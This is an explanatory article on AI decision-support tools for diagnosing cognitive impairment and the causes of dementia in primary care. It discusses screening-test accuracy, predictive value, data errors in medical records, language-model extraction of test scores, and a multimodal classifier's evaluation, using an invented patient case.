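# AI Decision Support for Diagnosing Cognitive Impairment in Primary Care

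## The diagnostic problem in primary care and what the software is asked to do

AI decision support for cognitive impairment is software that uses a patient's history, cognitive test results and medical record to advise a clinician on which conditions could explain the problem and what to do next. The clinician makes the decision. In primary care, the clinician is the person a patient sees first, who may be a family doctor, general practitioner (GP), nurse practitioner or physician assistant.

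### Is there impairment, and what causes it?

A clinician who hears that a patient has become forgetful has to determine whether there is measurable impairment and, if so, what is causing it.

For the first, the clinician needs a short cognitive test and an informant history, an account of the patient's changes from someone who knows them well. Two widely used tests, the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) and the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), are scored out of 30, with lower scores meaning worse performance. The clinician then uses everyday function to distinguish two grades of severity. People with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) have a measurable decline but still run their own lives, while in dementia the decline is severe enough to impair everyday life. MCI can stay stable for years, but the *5-Step Brain Health Work-up*, a primary care guide from the University of California,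 San Francisco (UCSF), estimates that about 60% of patients with MCI go on to develop dementia.

Dementia is a syndrome, so the word describes a patient's state without specifying the cause. The differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain the findings, ordered by likelihood or urgency. The table gives the main progressive diseases on that list, with US figures from the Alzheimer's Association's *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* (2026).

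| Cause | What happens in the brain | Share of dementia cases | Typical early signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | The protein amyloid builds up outside nerve cells, and tau inside them | 60–80%, mostly alongside another disease | Trouble recalling recent conversations, names or events; apathy; depression |
| Vascular dementia | Damaged blood vessels leave tissue short of blood and oxygen | 5–10% on its own, far more in combination | Slowed thinking; difficulty deciding, planning or organising |
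| Dementia with Lewy bodies | Clumps of the protein alpha-synuclein form in the cortex | About 5% on its own | Disturbed sleep; well-formed visual hallucinations; symptoms that vary through the day |
| Frontotemporal dementia | Nerve cells in the frontal and temporal lobes die | About 3% in studies of people over 65, 10% in studies of younger people | Changes in personality, behaviour or language, with memory largely spared |

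Most patients have more than one disease, which the table's separate rows don't show. The Alzheimer's Association cites an autopsy study of 447 older people whose clinicians had believed they had Alzheimer's dementia. Only 3% had the brain changes of Alzheimer's disease alone. Another 82% had those changes plus at least one other disease, and 15% had something else instead. Software that names only one disease will at best be partly correct for most such patients.

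Treatable conditions can also cause or worsen cognitive symptoms. These reversible causes include drug side effects, an underactive thyroid, vitamin B12 deficiency, depression and sleep apnoea. They can coexist with a progressive disease, and treating them may still improve the patient's thinking.

Treatment depends on the cause of the impairment. UCSF warns that some antipsychotic drugs are likely to harm people with Lewy body dementia, and that drugs that help people with Alzheimer's or Lewy body disease can cause agitation in people with frontotemporal dementia. Patients with vascular disease benefit from measures that prevent further damage to the brain's blood supply.

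In this invented case, the clinician has to work out both the cause and the severity of a patient's impairment. Mrs A is 74. Her daughter reports 14 months of forgetfulness, and her MoCA score is 21. She has low mood, and she takes oxybutynin for her bladder and apixaban, an anticoagulant. Her forgetfulness fits Alzheimer's disease, but her low mood could be either an early sign of it or a separate, treatable cause of poor memory. UCSF also lists oxybutynin among the drugs with serious cognitive side effects. Nobody has yet recorded whether she still manages her money and her cooking, so the clinician cannot say whether she has MCI or dementia.

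### How much primary care misses

Many people with dementia have no diagnosis. In *Undiagnosed dementia and mortality among older adults*, Aliberti, Avelino-Silva and colleagues (2026) applied matching criteria to national samples of people aged 65 and over, interviewed in 2015 and 2016. Of those who met the criteria for dementia, 45.1% in the United States and 76.1% in Brazil reported no diagnosis from a clinician.

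That measure depends on what people report, and people often leave out a diagnosis. *The Undoing of a Diagnosis* (Qian and Chen, 2025) linked the same US survey to insurance claims and found that 41% of people with a dementia diagnosis in their claims had not mentioned it to the interviewer. Some of the "undiagnosed" Americans therefore probably had a diagnosis on file. Claims records still give a similar total. *Performance of ICD10 Code-Based Dementia Case Definition* (Gianattasio, Steffan and colleagues, 2026) found that claims to Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, captured only 50% of the people whom the survey classified as having dementia. About half is a fair working figure for the United States.

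England does somewhat better. According to NHS England's *Primary Care Dementia Data, June 2026* (2026), 66.2% of people aged 65 or over with dementia had a recorded diagnosis at the end of June, though the total number with dementia is an estimate. The gap can also narrow with time. *Prevalence of dementia in Singapore* (2025) reports that the undiagnosed share there fell from 70.6% in 2013 to 51.5% in 2023. MCI is diagnosed much less often than dementia, and the Alzheimer's Association cites an estimate that only 8% of older Americans with MCI have a diagnosis.

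Decision support can close only part of this gap. Aliberti and colleagues found that people with undiagnosed dementia were less likely to complain about their memory, and software that starts from a history and a test score cannot help until somebody raises a concern.

For patients who do come in with symptoms, the main evidence on clinicians' unaided judgement is a 2022 Cochrane review by Creavin and colleagues. It combined eight primary care studies of dementia, with 2,790 patients, mostly in Europe. GPs' judgement had a sensitivity of 58%, meaning that they recognised 58 of every 100 patients who had dementia. Its specificity was 89%, meaning that they correctly judged 89 of every 100 patients without dementia to be free of it. For cognitive impairment of any degree, four studies gave a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 73%. GPs seem to notice impairment more readily than they identify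 it as dementia. The pooled figures are only rough estimates, since sensitivity for dementia ranged from 34% to 91% across studies.

Diagnosis remains difficult even with formal tests. *Primary care detection of Alzheimer's disease using a self-administered digital cognitive test* (Tideman, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on patients at 19 Swedish primary care centres whose physicians had MMSE and MoCA results and a CT scan of the brain. The physicians judged correctly whether patients were impaired in 73% of cases, compared with a full battery of tests at a memory clinic. They were right in 70% of cases about whether the patient had symptomatic Alzheimer's disease, which the researchers confirmed by testing spinal fluid or scanning the brain for amyloid. The study admitted only patients whose physician already thought a neurodegenerative disease reasonably possible, and these patients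 are probably harder to tell apart than older patients in general.

### Why specialist waits matter

Primary care doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis usually refer the patient to a specialist. *Evaluation of Suspected Dementia* (2025), a review for American family doctors, recommends referral to a neurologist when symptoms begin before the age of 60, when behaviour is severely disturbed, or when the diagnosis is unclear. Diagnoses are often unclear, and the Alzheimer's Association's *2025 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* (2025) reports that 55% of primary care physicians who look after people with Alzheimer's say their communities have too few dementia specialists. Fewer than half of specialist referrals end in a completed assessment, according to *A Stakeholder-Engaged Process to Design and Implement the Assessment of Cognitive Complaints* (2025).

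In the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *2025 survey of memory assessment services*, which covered England, Wales and Jersey, the median wait from referral to diagnosis was 137 days, five more than in 2023. The Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership notes that services vary widely in staffing and in the diagnoses they give. For the United States, *Projected effect of a high performing blood test on wait times* (Mattke, Chen and colleagues, 2026) projects a 23-month wait for specialists in 2027, or 15 months if primary care clinicians first used an accurate blood test for Alzheimer's disease. The model relies on estimates from five experts, so the exact months deserve little weight. It is more useful for showing that the queue is as short as it is because primary care finds so few people with mild cognitive impairment. A tool that finds more of them without sorting them would make the wait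 longer.

Delay is also more harmful now that lecanemab and donanemab, antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain, slow Alzheimer's disease in its early stages. Expert criteria for lecanemab require an MMSE score between 22 and 30 (*Therapeutic Time Window of Disease-Modifying Therapy for Early Alzheimer's Disease*, 2026), and a patient can drop below 22 while waiting. While she waits, a patient like Mrs A may spend months taking a drug that is impairing her memory.

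Specialist clinics do not always identify the cause of a patient's dementia either. *A national survey of dementia diagnosis and care in English memory services* (Kelsey, Demnitz-King and colleagues, 2026) cites audits from 2019 to 2023 in which over two-thirds of patients received a diagnosis of "unspecified dementia".

### Four tasks for the software

Decision support in this setting has four tasks, though a given product may attempt only some of them. It ranks the possible causes and gives reasons. It recommends tests, chiefly blood tests and brain imaging, to confirm or exclude those causes. It flags patients with rapidly progressive dementia (RPD), which means dementia within one year of the first cognitive symptom or incapacity within two years, because they cannot wait months for an appointment. It also flags patients who may qualify for an anti-amyloid antibody while their disease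 is still in its early stages.

For Mrs A, the software has to rank Alzheimer's disease, depression and oxybutynin as possible causes, and allow for all three contributing. The recommended tests would start with the inexpensive blood tests that UCSF advises for every patient with a cognitive concern. Her 14 months of symptoms do not rule RPD in or out. She would meet the definition if she had lost her independence within the first year, which is another reason to ask her daughter about money and cooking. Her apixaban matters for the last task because the antibodies can cause bleeding in the brain.

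Developers build these functions from three kinds of software. A rule engine applies fixed if-then rules written by people, such as that a patient on oxybutynin should have a medication review. A trained classifier learns patterns from past patients whose diagnoses are known and returns a score or probability for each condition. A language model, trained on text, can read a clinic letter and write diagnoses and reasons in sentences.

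Products can combine them. *Initial specialist validation of clinical decision support recommendations* (Jannati, Toro-Serey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tablet test from Linus Health, the company behind the study. The patient repeats three words, draws a clock twice, then recalls the words. Trained models use roughly 2,000 features of the pen strokes and speech to place the patient in a green, yellow or red tier. A rule engine then combines the test findings with a health questionnaire and recommends a work-up, a check for reversible causes or a referral for anti-amyloid treatment. The rules use only items that the clinician can also see, such as the recall score and the clock drawings, so the clinician can trace a recommendation to its rule but cannot trace the tier to the features that produced it. The treatment pathway counts anticoagulation as a major contraindication, so Mrs A's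 apixaban would weigh against referring her for anti-amyloid treatment.

### Reading the accuracy figures

Sensitivity and specificity describe a test at one cut-off. A classifier produces a score, and developers can set the cut-off anywhere on it, so researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead. The AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The formulas for all three measures leave out how common the condition is.

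A clinician looking at a flag on the screen wants a different number, the positive predictive value: the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Prevalence, the share of all tested patients who have it, enters the calculation directly:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table applies this to 1,000 patients and a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

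| Prevalence | Patients with the condition | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |

At 5% prevalence, two in three flags are false, although the test has not changed. The absence of a flag becomes very reliable, because only 5 of the 860 unflagged patients have the condition.

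Dementia prevalence in primary care spans this whole range. In the studies Cochrane reviewed, between 2% and 56% of patients had dementia, with an average of 21%. At that average, based on the pooled figures for GPs' judgement, about 58% of the patients they think have dementia do have it; at 5% prevalence, it would be about 22%. Rare causes raise the same problem even when everyone tested has dementia. Lewy body disease on its own accounts for about 5% of cases, so a classifier for it will often be used at prevalences as low as the one in the bottom row of the table.

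*Plasma phospho-tau217 for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis in primary and secondary care* (2025) reports on a blood test in 1,767 people with cognitive symptoms in Sweden, Spain and Italy. The test's positive predictive value was 89–95% in specialist clinics and 82% in Swedish primary care. Overall accuracy was also lower in primary care, at 85% compared with 89–91%. A model that did well in a memory clinic therefore needs to be re-evaluated in general practice, as well as corrected for prevalence.

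Mrs A's MoCA score needs the same caution. About 57% of Tideman and colleagues' patients were impaired. A score below 26 identified 98% of them, but its specificity was only 27%. Of the patients who scored below 26, 63% were impaired on full testing, barely more than in the whole group. With a stricter cut-off, below 24, the share rose to 74%. Mrs A scored 21, below both cut-offs, so she is probably impaired, but the total score does not distinguish Alzheimer's disease from depression or the effects of oxybutynin.

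## The data that go in: history, cognitive tests and medical records

Decision support software uses what the patient and family report, the patient's cognitive test scores, and what earlier clinicians recorded. It usually cannot check this information, so any errors carry through to its advice.

### The history

The clinician asks when the first change appeared and how symptoms have progressed since. Gradual decline is typical of Alzheimer's disease, sudden drops suggest strokes, and marked variation from day to day suggests Lewy body disease. Families tend to date the onset from the first incident that alarmed them, such as an unpaid bill, although milder changes may go back years. The Alzheimer's Association's *Implementing Brief Cognitive Assessments in Adults Aged 55 and Older*, a 2026 workflow for US primary care, lists onset before 65 and rapidly progressive dementia among its high-priority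 reasons for referral. Both depend on the onset date, so a wrong date can create or remove a reason to refer.

Clinicians separate MCI from dementia by asking about daily function, but to interpret the answers they need to know what the patient used to do and why that changed. A man who never cooked has not lost the ability to cook, and a woman may have given up driving because of her eyesight. Both would count as impaired on a form that records only whether the patient needs help.

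The medicine list in a record shows what clinicians prescribed, which may not be what the patient takes. It can omit drugs a hospital started or the patient bought, and include drugs the patient stopped long ago. Mrs A's oxybutynin is an anticholinergic, which means it blocks acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that memory and attention depend on. Jannati and colleagues cite evidence that people draw clocks better after cutting down on such drugs, so oxybutynin could be lowering her test scores as well as causing symptoms.

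Low mood and poor sleep can temporarily lower a test score. A draft guideline that the Alzheimer's Association released for comment in summer 2025 advises against cognitive testing in primary care during a major depressive episode, when the patient is short of sleep, or soon after the patient starts a sedative or increases the dose. If Mrs A was in a major depressive episode when she scored 21 on the MoCA, a clinician following the draft would have postponed the test. Software that receives only the score cannot account for mood, sleep or medication.

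Patients often cannot supply this history themselves, because they may not remember their memory lapses and some brain diseases also reduce awareness of them. A bed partner is often the only person who sees the patient stop breathing during sleep, which suggests sleep apnoea, or act out dreams, which suggests Lewy body disease. Without an informant, the software loses much of its evidence on daily function and the pace of decline, and a patient who is unaware of any difficulty looks the same as one who has none. Informants make mistakes too. A son who telephones once a week may miss a lot, and a wife who gradually took over the bills may not think of it as a change.

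The Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) is a standard scale of dementia severity. A trained clinician interviews the patient and an informant who knows them well, then rates six areas, from memory to personal care. *DiAbot* (Alshamlan, 2026) describes a chatbot that conducts a similar interview without a clinician. The reported accuracy of 99.86% measures how well a decision tree reproduced the CDR's own scoring rule from ratings that clinicians had already made in a research cohort. Nobody has yet measured whether the chatbot obtains the right ratings.

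### What brief tests measure

The MoCA tests attention, naming, language, abstract thinking, orientation, drawing and the recall of five words, and adds the points into a single score. This score does not show where the patient lost points. Two people can both score 21, one after forgetting all five words and the other after struggling mainly with attention and drawing. The first pattern fits early Alzheimer's disease better, but software can use the difference only if it receives the subscores.

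Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to disease. Many of the tasks resemble schoolwork, so healthy people with little schooling can lose points, and highly educated people can decline considerably before they fall below a cut-off. The test is harder in a second language, and a patient who mishears a word cannot recall it correctly later. Clock drawing relies on the patient having grown up with clock faces. In *Clinical Practice Guideline on Cognitive Assessments*, Tampi, Rentz and colleagues (2025) call for cut-offs suited to race or ethnicity, education and language. To apply them, software would need data on the patient's schooling and the language of the test.

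The 2025 draft guideline covers adults aged 55 and over in US primary care and similar clinics. The panel considered only free tests in English or Spanish that take 15 minutes or less. It excluded the MMSE, which requires a licence, and digital tests. It compared the remaining tests with their names hidden, using 15 studies from primary care or the community. For tests with enough evidence to judge, the table shows results per 100 people tested, about 34 of whom are impaired.

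| Test | Who answers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False alarms | Draft advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD8 | Informant | 77% | 87% | 8 | 9 | Suggests using |
| SLUMS | Patient | 98% | 61% | 0 | 26 | Suggests using |
| IQCODE | Informant | 71% | 74% | 10 | 17 | Neither for nor against |
| MoCA | Patient | 57–98% | 10–72% | 0–15 | 19–59 | Suggests against |
| Mini-Cog | Patient | 39–50% | 73–78% | 17–21 | 15–18 | Suggests against |
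| Memory Impairment Screen | Patient | 17–73% | 87–98% | 9–28 | 2–9 | Suggests against |

The AD8, an eight-item questionnaire about change, did about as well as any of the tests that patients take themselves. This result is some of the better evidence for asking an informant. The Saint Louis University Mental Status examination (SLUMS) is a paper test similar to the MoCA.

Before seeing the results, the panel set limits of 5 missed cases and 10 false alarms per 100. Neither of the two tests it suggests meets both limits. The panel chose them because it considered missed cases worse than false alarms. The figures for SLUMS come from a single study of 433 people. Based on these figures, only about 57% of people with an abnormal score would be impaired, so the test is much better at ruling out impairment than at confirming it.

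The advice is conditional and may change. The Association's 2026 workflow still lists the full guideline as "forthcoming", and it advises practices that already use a validated test to keep it if it works well for them. Other countries' guidelines differ. *The role of general practitioners in dementia diagnosis*, a 2026 review, reports that the German and Latin American guidelines recommend the MoCA for primary care, and the Irish and Italian ones recommend the Mini-Cog. Software will therefore keep receiving scores from tests that the US panel advises against, and it has to identify which test each score came from.

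### A digital test in detail

The Digital Clock and Recall is Linus Health's tablet version of the Mini-Cog, a paper test. It takes about three minutes, and a medical assistant can give it without specialist training. The patient repeats three words, draws a clock from memory showing ten past eleven, copies another clock from the screen, and then recalls the words.

The first repetition is not scored. It mainly checks hearing and attention, because a patient who didn't take in the words can't be expected to recall them. During the drawings, the tablet records the pen's position and timing, and the software uses these to calculate speed, pauses and the placement of the clock's numbers and hands. The software also measures pauses, pitch and speech rate in the patient's answers. Together, these measurements give the trained models roughly 2,000 features.

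In the Digital Clock and Recall test, speech recognition software transcribes the recalled words, and each correct word earns one point. The test's software also rates the clock drawings from 0 to 100 and converts the rating into points. *Performance of Older Adults on the Digital Clock and Recall Test* (Hammers, Schulman and colleagues, 2025) gives the cut-offs: below 60 earns no points, 60 to 74 earns one, and 75 or more earns two. A total of 4 or 5 is green, 2 or 3 is yellow (borderline), and 0 or 1 is red (probable impairment).

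Suppose Mrs A recalls one word and scores 68 for her clock drawings, which gives her two points and puts her in the yellow tier. If the software fails to recognise the word, she drops to one point and the red tier. A clinician who thinks to check can play back the recording and correct the score.

Such errors are most likely in people whose speech differs from what the developers tested. Jannati and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has systematically evaluated the system in people with strong non-US accents, dysarthria (slurred or weak speech from poor muscle control) or aphasia (loss of language) after a stroke. The lack of testing in people with aphasia after a stroke matters because people who have had a stroke are also among those most likely to have vascular dementia.

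Hammers and colleagues studied the tablet test in primary care, at seven clinics in an Indiana health system. They gave the MoCA to 114 patients who had scored 3 or less on the tablet test, and 72% scored below the MoCA cut-off of 26. Patients with normal tablet scores did not take the MoCA, so the study cannot show how many impaired people the tablet test missed. A MoCA score below 26 is also weak confirmation of impairment, because many unimpaired Swedish patients scored below 26 in Tideman and colleagues' study. The researchers excluded anyone whose sight or hearing prevented them from completing the tablet test.

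There is less evidence on how much schooling and culture affect the digital score. Toro-Serey, Jannati and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Clock and Recall is More Equitable and Less Biased*, compared it with the MMSE in 706 research volunteers and concluded that it was less biased by ethnicity. The volunteers mostly spoke English, 85% were White, and they averaged 15 years of education. Primary care patients can be very different. In the 14 public clinics described in *Identifying Skill and Usability Barriers to Digital Health Tool Use*, a 2026 study from San Francisco, 45% of patients have a main language other than English, and more than half report difficulty getting or using digital health technology.

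*Digital Clock Assessment in South Asian Setting*, a pilot study of city residents aged 50 and over, gives a further reason for caution. About 42% had impaired scores on the digital clock test, compared with 17% on the Mini-Cog. Only two participants had reported any concern about their memory. The digital test may have picked up early decline that the Mini-Cog missed, or its cut-off may have been wrong for this population. Performance varied with education, which makes the second explanation plausible, but comparing two screening tests cannot show which explanation is right.

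### Finding concerns and scores in notes

The free text in medical records contains useful evidence of cognitive impairment, such as a remark that a patient's daughter now handles the pills, and language models can search for it. *Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records* describes a method in which researchers split each note into sections of up to 300 words and asked a model whether each section mentioned a cognitive concern. The model also had to quote the relevant words, so a reader could check the answer against the note. To save money, the researchers used a small model to discard text that clearly contained no concern. They used a larger model, GPT-4o, to improve accuracy.

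Extracting a test score is a narrower task, since the software has to find the right test, number and date. Zhang, Jethani and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in extracting cognitive exam dates and scores*, tested this on 722 notes from a New York health system. GPT-4 produced a fully correct list of MMSE scores and dates for 83% of the notes. That figure may be slightly high, because the reviewers built the answer key by correcting GPT-4's own output. In the 309 notes that two people reviewed, GPT-4 gave a wrong date 19 times, reported another test as the MMSE 17 times and invented a score 3 times. Today's models are much stronger than this 2023 version, but these types of error are still worth checking for. If software recorded Mrs A's MoCA score of 21 as an MMSE score, she would appear to fall just below the range for lecanemab, although her true MMSE score would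 probably be higher because the MoCA is the harder test.

In a January 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Jiazi Tian and colleagues had language models write and revise their own instructions. The study used more than 3,300 notes from 200 patients at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, according to the group's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline*. The research group, CLAI, describes the method in *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026). One agent classifies a patient's notes by whether they show a cognitive concern. A second agent analyses the cases it missed, and a third analyses its false alarms. Other agents turn their suggestions into a new prompt, and the cycle repeats until performance reaches a target or stops improving. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small enough to run on a hospital's own computers.

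The agents refined the prompt on a balanced set of cases, where sensitivity reached 91%. On a separate set, in which 33% of cases were positive, sensitivity was 62% and specificity 98%. By these figures, about 94% of flags were correct, but about 16% of unflagged patients had a cognitive concern.

Sensitivity is not calculated from prevalence, so the change in prevalence that CLAI cites cannot fully explain the lower sensitivity. The agents may have fitted the prompt too closely to the first set, or the second set may have contained subtler cases. A comparison with prompts refined by experts suggests that the first explanation is more likely. HealthDay (2026) reports the results as F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value and have a maximum of 1.0. The agents' prompts scored higher than the experts' on the refinement set (0.93 against 0.87) but lower on the new cases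 (0.74 against 0.81).

An independent expert then reviewed the cases where the software and the original human reviewers disagreed. In 7 of the 16 cases the software had apparently missed, the expert thought the software's answer was clinically correct. Counting those seven as correct would raise sensitivity to about 74%, still well short of 91%. The expert did not recheck cases where the software and the original reviewers agreed, so the review could not reveal errors they shared.

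Some of the errors came from the notes. The system did well with full narratives but poorly when a concern appeared only in a problem list. General practice notes are often brief, so the system could miss more concerns there than it did in Boston. A stronger model might interpret short entries better, but it would still miss observations nobody recorded.

### Missing and mistaken entries

A blank in the record may mean that a clinician asked and found nothing, or that nobody asked. The Alzheimer's Association (2026) noted that cognitive assessment is still not a consistent part of routine care, so the absence of a memory problem from a record is weak evidence that the patient has none. Software should store "no difficulty", "difficulty" and "not asked" as different answers. If a program treated the blank about Mrs A's money and cooking as "no difficulty", it would place her in the MCI group,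 when it should prompt the clinician to ask. Models trained on research cohorts fill such gaps in their own ways, which can hide that an answer is missing.

A wrong entry can do more harm than a blank, because nothing prompts the clinician to check it. Suppose Mrs A's daughter says that her mother became forgetful 14 months ago and stopped coping on her own ten months later. That would meet the definition of rapidly progressive dementia and call for urgent assessment. Now suppose an old note records Mrs A repeating questions and missing appointments a year before her daughter noticed anything. The decline would then have taken 22 months, and there would be much less reason for an urgent flag. But if the old note described a few days of confusion during an infection, the daughter's date was right, and software that used the earlier date would have removed a flag that Mrs A needed.

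An outdated medicine list could mislead the software. If Mrs A stopped taking oxybutynin a year ago but it is still on the list, the software may rank a drug effect among the most likely causes and suggest stopping the drug and retesting, which would delay the search for the real cause. If a hospital started her on apixaban and the practice never added it, a check for anticoagulants would miss it, and the software could suggest referring her for anti-amyloid antibody treatment without warning of the bleeding risk.

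## Ranking causes with models trained on patient cohorts

Early diagnostic aids for dementia used points and rules that people wrote by hand. The Hachinski Ischemic Score, which Vladimir Hachinski and colleagues published in 1975, awards points for features such as sudden onset, stepwise decline and previous strokes. A total of 7 or more suggests vascular dementia, and 4 or less suggests Alzheimer's disease. Later, researchers at Umeå University coded published diagnostic criteria as if-then rules. Statistical systems instead calculated their weights from patient data. The Disease State Index, a Finnish method, compares each of a patient's results with those of people whose diagnoses are known, then combines the comparisons into a number between 0 and 1.

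Trained classifiers extend the statistical approach to hundreds of inputs. During training, a classifier processes the records of thousands of diagnosed patients, compares its output with each diagnosis, and adjusts its weights to reduce the error.

### From a patient's record to thirteen probabilities

*AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data* (Xue, Kowshik and colleagues, 2024) describes the most detailed model of this kind, built with data from 51,269 people in nine research datasets. About 88% of them came from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC), which pools records from Alzheimer's research centres across the United States. None of the datasets consists of general practice records.

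The model has 13 outputs. Three describe the patient's overall state (normal cognition, MCI or dementia), and the other ten are causes. The table shows how many of the 22,063 people with dementia were diagnosed with each cause, and how closely the model's scores later matched those of neurologists who rated the same cases, measured as a correlation where 1.0 is perfect agreement.

| Cause category | People with this diagnosis | Share of people with dementia | Correlation with neurologists |
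|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 17,346 | 79% | Above 0.7 |
| Frontotemporal dementia and related disorders | 3,076 | 14% | About 0.5 |
| Psychiatric conditions, including depression | 2,700 | 12% | About 0.5 |
| Vascular disease, including stroke | 2,032 | 9% | About 0.5 |
| Lewy body and Parkinson's disease dementia | 2,003 | 9% | Above 0.7 |
| Other conditions, such as tumours and Huntington's disease | 1,234 | 6% | Less consistent |
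| Systemic and external factors, including drugs, alcohol and infection | 808 | 4% | Less consistent |
| Traumatic brain injury | 265 | 1% | Less consistent |
| Normal pressure hydrocephalus (excess fluid in the brain) | 138 | 0.6% | Less consistent |
| Prion disease | 114 | 0.5% | Less consistent |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many people had several diagnoses. Neurologists defined the categories by who would look after the patient. For example, they grouped Parkinson's disease dementia and Lewy body disease together because movement disorder specialists usually manage both. These categories are less helpful for reversible causes. Mrs A's oxybutynin would come under systemic and external factors, along with infections, alcohol and metabolic disorders. A high score for that category would prompt her clinician to look for a treatable cause but wouldn't indicate which one.

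The software first converts each item in the record into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. It multiplies numerical items such as age by learned weights and takes the embeddings for categories such as sex from a lookup table. A separate image network compresses each MRI scan into 256 numbers. Besides the scans, the researchers used 391 items covering history, medication, laboratory results, cognitive tests and everyday function.

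A transformer, the type of network used in language models, then combines the embeddings. It calculates how much each item should affect the interpretation of the others, so a poor recall score can count differently depending on the patient's age or depression score. A final layer turns the result into 13 probabilities.

Few patients have all 391 items, so the researchers hid items during training to prepare the model for gaps. In each round, they shuffled each patient's items, kept a random number of them and hid the rest. The model therefore trained on records ranging from a single item to the full set. A hidden item adds nothing to the calculation, so the software does not have to fill the gap with a guess such as an average score.

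In general practice, however, data are not missing at random. A clinician may skip a cognitive test because the patient seems well or is too ill to take it. Hiding items at random during training teaches the model to make predictions without a test score, but not what a missing score might indicate about the patient. The software should also show the clinician which items were missing, because a probability based on five items otherwise looks the same as one based on 300.

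Some diagnoses were missing too, because some datasets concentrated on a single disease and did not record the others. Where a diagnosis was missing, the researchers excluded that output from the error calculation, so the patient's record could still help train the remaining outputs.

The model estimates the probability of each of the ten causes separately, so the probabilities do not have to add up to 100%. It can give a patient 80% for Alzheimer's disease and 60% for vascular disease, meaning that each is probably present. A classifier that has to divide 100% among the causes cannot give two of them more than 50% each.

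### How well it separated the causes

The AUROC was 0.94 for distinguishing normal cognition, MCI and dementia, and 0.96 for the ten causes. To calculate the second figure, the researchers pooled every pairing of a patient with a cause and measured how often a correct pairing scored above an incorrect one. The 0.96 is less impressive than it looks, because Alzheimer's disease is so common in the data that a program can do well on this measure without telling patients apart. Based on the counts in the table, giving everyone with dementia the same ten scores, ordered by how common each cause is, would achieve an AUROC of about 0.87.

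Calculating the AUROC for each cause separately and averaging the ten results removes that advantage. On this measure, the fixed list would score 0.5. The model scored 0.91, which is a better guide to how well the model tells patients apart.

The researchers also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average positive predictive value as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. It averaged only 0.36 over the ten causes. For many of the rarer causes, a cut-off low enough to catch most cases would therefore produce mainly false positives. The proportion of false positives among flagged patients would be even higher in general practice, where frontotemporal dementia and prion disease are much less common than in this dataset.

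The model performed worse on mixed disease. The researchers tested every combination of causes that at least 25 test patients had. For two causes together, the mean AUROC was 0.78 (range 0.63 to 0.97). The model did best on Lewy body disease with a psychiatric condition. For Alzheimer's disease with both vascular disease and a psychiatric condition, the AUROC was 0.73.

Primary care clinicians see many patients before they develop dementia, and the model provided little information about the cause in these patients. Among people with dementia, it usually gave a higher Alzheimer's probability to those who had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. At the most favourable cut-off, the proportion scoring above it was 57 percentage points higher in the Alzheimer's group than in the others. Among people with MCI, the gap was 9 points. That is too small to guide an individual patient's care, although the difference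 is statistically significant and Xue and colleagues present it as support for early detection.

The model's results also depended on how much information it received. The researchers tested it on two datasets they had not used in training. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a research cohort, lacked about 69% of the data available in NACC, but the AUROC for normal cognition, MCI and dementia was still 0.91. The Framingham Heart Study, a long-running community study in Massachusetts, had 94% fewer items than NACC. The AUROC there fell to 0.68, and the model's dementia scores did not differ significantly between people with normal cognition and those with mild impairment.

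Framingham is the closer match to general practice, but its participants differed from NACC's in more than the number of items recorded, so missing data may not explain the whole drop. A clinician with a full history, a medication list and a MoCA score would also have more data to enter than Framingham could supply. The AUROCs for individual causes come only from NACC patients whom the researchers held back from training. The ranking of causes, the output a primary care clinician would want from the model, therefore has no comparable test outside the network that supplied most of the training data.

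The researchers also compared their transformer with CatBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. The two performed similarly on NACC data, but the transformer's AUROC was 0.02 to 0.21 higher on the two outside datasets. Its advantage is in handling unfamiliar and incomplete records.

### The 26.25% gain for neurologists

In the study's best-known result, adding the model's output to neurologists' assessments raised their AUROC by an average of 26.25%. This is a relative increase, so a rise from 0.70 to 0.88, for example, would be a gain of about 26%.

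Twelve neurologists each reviewed 100 NACC cases and gave each of the 13 categories a confidence score from 0 to 100. The researchers then averaged each neurologist's score with the model's probability and called the result "AI-augmented". The neurologists did not see the model's output, so it did not influence their diagnoses.

Averaging two imperfect sets of scores often improves accuracy because some of the errors cancel out. But a clinician who reads a recommendation has to decide whether to follow it, and may dismiss good advice or accept bad advice. The experiment shows that the model's scores contained information that the neurologists' scores lacked. It is still unknown whether neurologists or primary care clinicians would use that information well.

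The test conditions may also have exaggerated the gain. The sample had seven cases of each cause, so prion disease was as common as Alzheimer's disease, and prion disease showed the largest improvement, at 73%. The neurologists worked from files, and one pointed out that the files did not describe when symptoms began or how they progressed, both standard parts of a history. The neurologists also used the scale differently. One made the scores add up to 100, according to how much each cause contributed, while another gave 70 or more to any cause that was probably present, however small its contribution. The first method gives a second disease a low score even when the neurologist is sure of it, which can lower the measured accuracy in mixed cases.

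In a parallel test, seven neuroradiologists rated 70 dementia cases from MRI scans and basic personal details. Averaging their scores with the model's raised the AUROC by 16.19%, but this test has the same limits.

### Which diagnosis counts as correct

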